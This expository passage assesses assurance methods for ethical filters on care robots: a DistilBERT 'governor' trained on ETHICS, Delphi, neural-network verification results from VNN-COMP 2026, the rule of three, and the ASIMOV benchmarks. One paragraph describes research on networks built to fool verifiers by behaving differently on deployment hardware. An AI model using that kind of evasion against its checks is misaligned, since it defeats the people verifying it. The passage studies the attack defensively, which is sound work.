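The error rates may differ on robot tasks, because the 2,782 texts were probably not robot tasks. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) released the ETHICS dataset, which has 13,910 development examples of commonsense judgements. The governor's designers held back 20% of their data for validation, and 20% of 13,910 is exactly 2,782, which suggests that the texts came from ETHICS.

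Those texts may also have been easier than average. To build a separate "hard test" set, Hendrycks and colleagues trained DistilBERT and a similar small model on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and picked out the examples on which the two models did worst. The development examples come from the remainder. BERT-base, of which DistilBERT is a compressed version, scored 86.5% on the ordinary commonsense test and 48.7% on the hard one, slightly worse than guessing. The hard set exaggerates the problem because its examples were chosen for difficulty, but it shows that a good average can hide a large group of cases where the model does no better than chance. BERT-base's higher score on the ordinary test also suggests that some of the governor's errors come from its particular model and training, which a designer could improve.

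### Confident mistakes

The governor's training also gives reason to doubt p. During training, the model receives a penalty, or loss, for each text, equal to −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gives each label 50%, 0.01 if it gives the correct label 99%, and 4.6 if it gives the wrong label 99%.

As training went on, the average loss on the training texts fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05. On the validation texts, which the model had not trained on, it rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. This pattern is called *overfitting*, where the model memorises its training examples and gets worse at assigning probabilities to new ones. By the end, its validation loss was far higher than that of a program that always answered 50–50.

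A model can have a loss this high and still be right 73% of the time if it is extremely confident when it is wrong. The paper does not make clear whether the accuracy and the final loss belong to the same version of the model. If they do, and the correct answers add nothing to the loss, the wrong 26.7% have an average loss of about 6.6, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about one in 700.

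To be useful as a risk estimate, p should be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of texts with p near 0.9 are unacceptable. The loss curve suggests that this model's p is not calibrated. The uncertainty term can't correct for this, because U is close to zero whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong. An unacceptable instruction with p = 0.001 has a risk score of about 0.1004. To catch it, a hospital would need to set the threshold so low that the arm would refuse nearly everything.

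Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting and suggest better regularisation and more varied data. Stopping the training earlier is another standard remedy. They also describe the behaviour as consistent with a conservative safety filter. But a conservative filter would accept more false alarms to reduce its misses, and the share of unacceptable texts this one misses is larger than the share of acceptable texts it blocks.

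They also note that the risk scores gather in two clusters, around 0.10–0.15 and 0.65–0.70, which they interpret as routine and dangerous tasks. By the formula above, these clusters correspond to p below about 0.11 and above about 0.94. The clusters show that the model is usually confident, but an overfitted model would be confident even if many of its judgements were wrong.

### What the labels record

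In the commonsense part of ETHICS, a narrator describes something they did, and the label records whether they clearly should not have done it. A label of "acceptable" therefore means only "not clearly wrong", which is a low standard for letting a robot act.

About half of the examples are one or two sentences long. Hendrycks and colleagues paid online workers to write these in pairs, with one describing clearly wrong behaviour and the other not. Five other workers relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The rest are stories of up to six paragraphs from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the narrator was in the wrong. The researchers kept stories with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, and removed highly political or sexual stories.

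Excluding disputed questions makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases where a robot would most need good judgement. The governor's error rate of about 27% is for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong in ETHICS, even though a firefighter might have to do it, because the labels are meant for ordinary circumstances. They also rest on the assumption that the text contains all the information that matters.

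The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. When English-speaking workers in India relabelled the test set, their majority verdicts matched 93.9% of the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the differences came from idioms and misunderstandings, and only some from culture. That is plausible, but the comparison covered one other country and was made after the disputed examples had been removed, so it is weak evidence about moral disagreement across the world.

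Small wording changes can also alter a verdict. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". When the researchers changed the name to "Ruth", the probability fell to 46%. With τ at 0.4, the governor would block the first version and allow the second. The researchers couldn't explain the change and called for work to make models more transparent.

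They also tested whether a model's uncertainty could identify cases people disagree about, using about 1,000 stories that had split the Reddit voters. They scored each model by the chance that it was less certain about a randomly chosen disputed story than about a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing would score 50%. BERT-large scored 58% and the best model 69%. The governor's U is a similar measure of uncertainty, so it would probably be a poor signal for when to ask a nurse.

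Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ETHICS dataset as a way "to measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", meaning that it is large enough to test what a model has already learned but too small to teach it ethics. The governor uses it for training anyway. The governor's instructions are also quite unlike the training texts, since they are commands about the future, such as "Give Mia her cocoa", and ETHICS consists of people's accounts of what they have done.

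### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect sentence classifier would make mistakes on the ward. Suppose a nurse tells the robot "Give Mia her cocoa" 100 times, and the drink is dangerously hot 10 of those times. Because the text is the same each time, the filter will either let through 10 scalding drinks or block 90 harmless ones, and more training on text won't help.

The same problem arises with anything the speaker leaves out: a child behind the robot, a patient's allergy, or whether the woman in the bed agreed to let the robot wash her. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present their governor as a check on a task's intention that would complement ordinary physical safety controllers, and they plan to add cameras and proximity sensors. This division of labour is reasonable for a request to stab someone. But they also write that the score separates routine tasks from those close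 to people, and a filter without sensors can do this only if the text mentions the people.

A designer could use another model to write a fuller description based on the scene, such as "Hand a near-boiling drink to a three-year-old." The filter would then have the relevant facts, but only if the other model detected the steam and included that detail.

### Formal compliance and interpretability

The preprint's published algorithm is a classifier with a threshold. Its only symbolic step is comparing R with τ. It contains no obligations or logical rules, although the introduction lists symbolic obligation reasoning among the parts of the system. The introduction also says that "formal compliance conditions are derived", but the paper doesn't derive any. The conclusion leaves formal stability analysis to future work.

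We can still prove that, if the software runs as written, the arm never starts a task whose risk score is τ or more. The proof takes one line, but it covers only the score, not harm. The filter could let through all 419 unacceptable texts that the model missed without violating this property.

The paper also claims that its governor is more interpretable than purely data-driven filters, but it reports no comparison with another filter and no test of whether people understand the governor's decisions. An engineer can look up the weights and see that the arm stopped because an instruction scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.4. But the formula doesn't explain why DistilBERT gave that instruction a p of about 0.9, and by the derivation above, the score depends on the instruction only through p. Asking a language model for its reasons wouldn't reliably explain this either, since its account may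 not match its computation.

The simple design has two advantages. A hospital can inspect the threshold, change it and record who changed it. For example, it can lower the threshold for a children's ward and measure the effect on both error rates. The fallback is also always the same movement, so engineers can check it thoroughly, whatever the language model does. Many learned systems offer neither advantage. However, a fixed fallback assumes that stopping is harmless, which would be false if a nurse had just told the robot to catch a falling child.

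### Delphi, a larger filter for moral judgements

Some of the governor's errors come from its small model and dataset. Delphi, a much larger system first described in the preprint *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), predicts people's moral judgements of everyday situations. It does the same job as the governor's language model, though it isn't a robot filter. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later evaluation.

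Delphi has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million judgements from several datasets, including the short commonsense examples from ETHICS. It outputs a verdict and a few words of comment, and the verdict can change with context. For example, it rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

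On examples held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched those of the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, scored 79.5%. The comparison favours Delphi, because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so we can't tell how many bad actions a filter based on Delphi would let through.

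Training Delphi on a thousand times as much data cut its errors by only about half. In one series of tests, its accuracy rose from 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples to 93.2% with all of them.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected about 105 of them (1.3%), but the rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or social class, such as homeless people. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", which suggests that Delphi had partly confused the rights people should have with those they have in practice. With the original wording, extra training on topics such as race and gender reduced the overall rate from 1.3% to 0.7%.

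Delphi's cultural knowledge was patchy too. It recognised that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The people who supplied its judgements were mainly educated, white Americans.

Critics' deeper objection is that a model trained on averaged judgements can only approximate the views of the population that supplied them, as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a separate study of Delphi, summarises the same critics' point that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority or the status quo, which doesn't make it correct. Better accuracy would not answer this objection. If most of the labellers thought it was fine to talk over a confused patient, a filter that always agreed with them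 would have a perfect score and still allow a robot to insult the patient in this way.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that Delphi describes what particular people think, and they don't necessarily endorse the judgements it was trained on. They base the method on an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct those judgements, so the researchers built a hybrid version of Delphi that partly does this.

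The hybrid breaks a situation into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each, along with verdicts from hand-written rules such as "do not kill". It then looks for contradictions, uses an optimisation program to find the set of verdicts that fits together best, and takes a majority vote. For "mass genocide for greater good", it weighs a positive verdict on achieving a greater good against negative ones on genocide and killing, and concludes that the act is wrong. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult, morally charged questions from users, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary test examples. A reader can see which verdicts decided the outcome, but many of them still come from the neural network, which doesn't show how it reached them.

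The researchers conclude that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for people's everyday ethical decisions. Delphi and the governor both use language models that are several years old, and even GPT-4, one of the more recent models in Delphi's evaluation, dates from 2023. We therefore can't infer from their error rates how often a filter built on one of the strongest models of 2026 would be wrong.

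A higher score from a newer model would also need careful interpretation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the tests mainly check whether a model matches human judgements of carefully curated scenarios. This may not show how well the model would reason in use, since a robot on a ward like Mia's receives ambiguous instructions that nobody has screened out.

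## What can be proved about a trained network?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can prove some things about it even though nobody wrote it by hand. In *neural network verification*, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. The verifier may find a proof, find a *counterexample* (an input in the set whose output breaks the condition), or run out of time.

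The imaginary drinks filter had only 1,818 possible inputs, so an engineer could test them all. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no computer could try every combination. A verifier therefore has to check whole sets of inputs at once.

### A network with two units

A ReLU, the most common building block in this field, is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Engineers call the unit active when its input is positive and inactive when it is not. Consider this small network:

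f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose f is a risk score, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds don't prove the condition, because 1 is greater than 0.6.

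The range is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent. No input can give a score of 1, because that would require both ReLU(x) = 1, which needs x = 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which needs x to be at most 0.5. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", though it adds that they work well in practice. The interval method is *sound*, meaning that it never proves anything false, because the true range always lies inside the calculated one. But it is *incomplete*, meaning that it can fail to prove something true.

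The engineer can get the exact range by splitting the problem according to which units are active. ReLU(x) equals x throughout the set, so only the other unit is undecided:

- If x is at most 0.5, the undecided unit is inactive and f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the unit is active and f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, so the score never exceeds 0.6. The proof needs the algebra as well as the split. If the engineer had used intervals again for the case where x is at least 0.5, she would have calculated a range of 0 to 1 and still had no proof.

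### Why verification can take so long

With n undecided units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 units give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some combinations of active and inactive units are impossible, but a verifier has to do some computation to discover which. For example, if the small network also contained ReLU(x − 0.7), that unit could never be active while ReLU(x − 0.5) was inactive, so there would be three cases instead of four.

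Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample (an input that violates the property) by running the network once, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. To prove that there is no counterexample, a verifier may have to rule out a huge number of cases.

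If the common belief is right, no verifier can handle every large network in a reasonable time. Verification is still possible in principle, because a ReLU network has finitely many cases and a verifier can check them all given enough time. By contrast, the halting problem rules out a perfect checker for arbitrary programs, however long it runs. The result also does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify.

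*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built from 100 random instances of 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem. The benchmark's designer turned each puzzle into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which breaks its condition exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This kind of construction makes verification hard in theory, but four of the competition's verifiers solved all 100 cases, with puzzles of up to 100 variables.

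How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network is written. Another benchmark in the competition uses a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are undecided, which makes the same property harder to prove. Developers can also train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, though this usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

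### Bounds first, cases later

The best verifiers avoid most of the cases with *bound propagation*. For each undecided unit, the verifier replaces the bent ReLU function with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. Straight lines are easy to add and subtract, so the verifier can track how the units depend on the same input.

In the small network, the line above ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0.5x. Subtracting it from x shows that f(x) is at least 0.5x, which is never negative. For the line below, the verifier can choose any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 0, the line is 0 and f(x) is at most x, which can reach 1, so the proof fails. With a slope of 1, the line is x − 0.5 and f(x) is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The verifier has found the exact range, 0 to 0.5, without splitting anything. α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

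In a deep network, the small gaps between the lines and the true functions build up from layer to layer, so even the best slopes may not give bounds tight enough to prove the condition. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*. It splits one undecided unit into its active and inactive cases and calculates bounds for each. It discards any case in which the bounds now prove the condition and splits the others again. If it eventually discards every case, the condition holds for the whole set.

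### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%; its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. A deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation, without splitting, solved 46%.

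The winner's results on six of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
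| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem on VGG16, the largest network, but fewer than two-thirds of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, which determines whether most of the network's units are on or off. Larger changes to the image would leave more units undetermined.

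The 94% is also not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose how far the inputs could vary and, for some benchmarks, removed problems that a basic method could solve. The time limits were short, at 20 seconds for each sentence and 100 seconds for each vision transformer problem. A hospital could let a verifier run for a month, though that may not help much if each extra undecided unit doubles the work.

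Verifiers also contain bugs. One called NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results in the main track, and even the winner gave one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, so they count it as wrong only if another verifier produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had also removed problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

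Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers supply such proofs, a regulator who followed Englert and colleagues' advice to demand one would often receive only the result "holds".

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In the field's best-known success, Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network receives five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and an intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and advises either that the aircraft is clear of conflict or that it should turn.

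Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Their verifier extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It allowed the ReLU units to have temporarily wrong values, repaired them one by one, and split a unit into cases only when the repairs failed. Many of the 300 units needed neither repair nor splitting.

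Some of the original proofs took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of about two minutes per problem, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. They found counterexamples in 47, so the prototype violated the desired property in about a quarter of the problems. A developer who knows this before a flight can retrain the network or restrict its use in the region where it fails.

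The small size of the networks helped, and so did the meaning of their inputs. "Far enough away" is a condition on distance, which the network receives or can derive directly from its inputs. Aviation engineers could therefore write the specification in the same quantities the network uses. They also had a clear idea of the right advice in extreme cases. The proofs don't show that the aircraft will miss each other. Showing that would require a model of how the aircraft move and whether they follow the advice.

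Verifiers have had similar results on other networks with physical inputs. A Collins Aerospace benchmark uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, which included checks that the estimate stays within an expected range for given readings.

The imaginary drinks filter would be a good candidate for verification. Even if temperature and age could take any value in their ranges, a verifier could probably prove within seconds that the filter never permits a drink above 48 °C for a child under five. The proof would apply to Mia only if someone gave the network her correct age.

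### Transformers and language

The filters that judge instructions or scenes are mostly *transformers*, the type of network behind modern language models. Transformers have an attention step that computes a weighted average over the words, using the softmax function to turn each word's score into a weight. Softmax is curved everywhere, so unlike a ReLU, it can't be split into cases that are exactly linear.

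Researchers are finding tighter bounds for attention. Suppose a verifier has only a range for each word's score and must find the largest possible weighted average of the words' values. With 20 words, there are over a million ways to set every score to the top or bottom of its range. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that one of these combinations gives the maximum, and that only about 20 of them need checking. Raising a word's score pulls the average towards that word's value, so the words with high values should have their highest scores and the others their lowest. The verifier only has to find the cutoff between high and low values. They also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. They tested their method on attention models for small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects.

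Researchers have so far proved much narrower claims about larger language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. In the second of the model's 12 layers, with perturbations of up to 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of one type of query about attention, compared with 0.2% for an older method. These certificates apply to computations inside an early layer, but a ward would need a certificate for the final answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. They remain sound, but they may fail to prove properties that are true.

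Text also creates a problem that temperatures don't, because there is no natural range of sentences between two sentences. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. It recommends restricting proofs to sets with a simple structure. An engineer could, for example, check every instruction of the form "Give [name] her [drink]". With 1,000 names and 50 drinks, that makes 50,000 sentences, few enough for a computer to test them all. But the proof wouldn't cover a nurse's instruction worded differently, such as "Mia's thirsty".

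The usual alternative is to work with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a language model. The safeNLP benchmark does this for sentences that matter for safety, such as medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. It generates variants of each sentence with the same meaning, by changing characters and words or by having a language model rephrase it. A larger model converts the variants into embeddings, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that a small network with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the correct label.

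The designers suggest that verified networks of this kind could serve as filters for larger language systems, which makes safeNLP the closest thing in the competition to a learned ethical filter. The winning verifier solved all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the results (61%) were counterexamples, even though the designers had trained the network to be robust on these boxes. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so these failures may matter less than they seem to. Each proof covers only the small network, not the larger model that produces the embeddings, and that model may place a new paraphrase outside the box.

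Robot models are still far larger than the networks in the competition. DistilBERT, the language model in Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's governor, has about 66 million parameters, roughly 900 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model from 2024, has about 7 billion, or about 100,000 times as many. It is only about 50 times as large as VGG16, but VGG16 has no attention. A VLA model also produces a long series of movements, each of which changes its next camera images, but the competition's standard problems cover only a single pass through a network.

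### From the verified network to the robot

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer on the robot rounds its numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors may add them in a different order, so their results may differ.

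Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that mislead verifiers by detecting the order or precision of the calculations and changing their behaviour accordingly. Such a network could behave differently on the robot than on the verifier's computer. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including those that account for the rounding in their own calculations. They also argue that covering every possible deployment would take much more computation.

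These networks were designed to deceive. A hospital that trains its own filter is unlikely to produce one by accident, but it might buy one from a supplier it has no reason to trust. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and change the verdict only when the score is close to the threshold. A developer can reduce this risk by proving a stricter condition, for example that the score stays below 0.59 when the limit is 0.6.

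The competition's organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small margin, so a verifier that proved a property and another that "refuted" it could both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and ran every counterexample with a fixed version of the same software. They put outputs that missed the condition by up to 0.0001 in a separate category, which they did not penalise. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the borderline cases reproducible but cannot settle them for every implementation.

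Routine engineering can cause bigger differences. If a developer compresses a network to fit the robot's computer, or retrains it after a complaint, the old proof no longer covers the new network.

### Proofs about a wrong verdict

Most of the competition's image problems concern *robustness*, the property that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. Robustness is desirable because a speck of dust on the camera shouldn't change an ethical judgement, but a robust network's judgement can still be wrong.

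Suppose a care robot is about to lift a woman out of bed. She is frightened of the machine and is gripping the rail, but the filter classifies her as calm from the camera image and permits the lift. A verifier then proves that the filter would still permit it if every pixel in the image changed by up to 1/255 of its range. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the filter makes the same mistake on all these images. A filter that ignored the camera and always permitted the action would be robust to any change in the image.

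An engineer can partly fix this by starting from images that people have already labelled. The *certified accuracy* of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly after any small change. One network in the competition, trained to recognise ten kinds of object, had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5% for those larger changes. These figures measure correctness only around the test images, so for a new patient they are again only statistical evidence.

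The area around each image is also very small. If the robot moved a step to the left, most pixels would change by far more than 2/255. One of the competition's benchmarks tests object recognition for indoor robots when the camera moves, and its designers give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of how far. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

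To prove something about how a network treats frightened people, an engineer would need to define the set of all images that contain one. A verifier needs that set described with inequalities, such as "pixel 4,017 is between 0.31 and 0.33". Nobody knows which inequalities pick out fear, and anyone who did could use them as the filter instead of training a network. Word vectors have the same limitation, since a box around the embedding of "she looks scared" contains whatever the language model places there, which may not all describe fear. The difficulty of specifying ethical terms therefore also arises for an ordinary fact about the scene, before anyone asks what the robot ought to do.

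Some useful properties avoid the problem by comparing the network's outputs with each other. An engineer could ask for proof that a hotter drink never gets a lower risk score, or that changing a patient's name never changes the verdict, as changing "Lauren" to "Ruth" did in the ETHICS tests. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal certificates of fairness for language models, partly because replacing a word with a synonym can alter a prediction. A new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can express comparisons between several runs of a network. One benchmark that uses it tests the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. The best verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 properties, so networks that pass many other tests can still fail this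 one. However, a filter that always permits the action would pass every such comparison.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to produce the images. In a benchmark based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, a generator network receives the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It produces the corresponding camera image, which the controller uses to steer. Joining the two networks reduces the input from a whole image to four numbers and lets an engineer state a property about the aircraft's position, which was impossible with pixels alone. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems in the benchmark.

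The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. A developer can check the taxiway generator by parking an aircraft two metres from the centre line, taking a photograph and comparing it with the generated image. The same check for the care robot would require a generator with an input for how frightened the patient is, and no instrument can measure fear to set that input. If the generator had learned fear from photographs of people screaming, the proof would not cover a patient who goes quiet when frightened.

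## How much assurance can testing give?

Testing a filter requires only examples that people have labelled. A hospital can give the filter a thousand pictures of frightened patients and count its mistakes, even though nobody can write the inequalities that pick out a frightened face. This gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof, and its strength depends on how many examples the testers use and where they found them.

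### The rule of three

Suppose a robot hands over drinks n times in testing and none of them is too hot. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

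p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 95% describes the test, not the robot. A robot with a failure rate above that limit would pass all n trials less than one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Testing time at one trial a minute | Expected failures at that rate in 10,000 actions a day |
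|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years | 1 every 100 days |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the developer retrains the filter to fix the failure, the result is a new filter and testing must start again. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a developer runs 3,000 trials on each of 20 versions of a filter, and each version fails once in a thousand trials on average, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will have no failures. A hospital should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one on offer passed.

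Even a 1% error rate means about 100 errors a day for a filter that judges 10,000 actions daily. If one in 100 of those actions is unacceptable, and the filter misses 1% of unacceptable actions and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones, about 99 of the errors will be false alarms and one will be a miss.

The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the filter allows, so only tests on unacceptable actions help to bound it. Ruling out a miss rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 such actions. If they make up 1% of what a robot is about to do, the tester would have to watch about 300,000 actions to find enough. In a hospital, waiting for that many unacceptable actions would also put patients at risk of injuries such as scalding. Testers therefore invent most of their unacceptable cases or build them from records of past accidents.

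### ASIMOV-2.0

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the benchmark in the first ASIMOV paper. It was built using records of injuries treated in about 100 American emergency departments. A language model turned the records into short scenarios and proposed an action for a robot in each. For a record of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, the proposed action was to tell the grandmother. Another model could criticise the result and send it back for revision. Five people then answered multiple-choice questions about which injury was most likely in each scenario, how severe it would be, and how the action would change the risk.

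The finished benchmark has 319 of these text scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pairs of an image and a rule about the robot's limits, such as the maximum weight it may lift. AI models generated the videos and images.

In September 2025, the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the text scenarios on average. They did worse at judging actions, which is the job of an ethical filter. The top scores were about 74% for judging an action's effect on the risk and about 66% for judging how severe an injury could be after the action. All three companies' models did worse on video than on text. Accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. It fell less for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's own video generator made the clips, which may have helped that model.

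For the images, Jindal and colleagues told each model the robot's limits and asked it to point to objects that the robot could safely handle. The models violated those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The researchers then trained one of Google's robotics models on 200 further examples, and its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. However, the same process generated both the training examples and the test, so the result doesn't show how much the model would improve on photographs of a real ward.

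These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But even a perfect score would give limited assurance. By the rule of three, 319 correct answers out of 319 are compatible with an error rate as high as 0.9%, or about 94 errors in 10,000 actions. For the 164 images, the limit would be 1.8%.

These limits would also apply only to cases drawn in the same way as the benchmark. To cover rare accidents, Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the records so that no type of injury dominated. This makes the test more thorough, but its mix of cases does not match that of any ward or home. A model could be excellent on the injuries that are common among Mia's neighbours and still get a low average, or do badly on those injuries and get a high one.

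### ASIMOV-Agentic and ASIMOV-Jailbreak

Google DeepMind announced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark on 30 July 2026, together with Gemini Robotics 2. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the family's reasoning model refuses unsafe calls from the VLA model, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) add in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it covers monitoring the surroundings. Neither announcement gives a score, and both refer readers to a separate technical report on safety.

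The company did publish charts for two other safety tests. Utomo (2026) reproduces the values in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software vendor's blog. The new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, and its predecessor scored 47.2%. For detecting people within a metre, the scores were 93.0% and 51.1%. The predecessor had been on the market for less than four months. A hospital that bought it in the spring would have had a model that followed fewer than half of the test's safety instructions.

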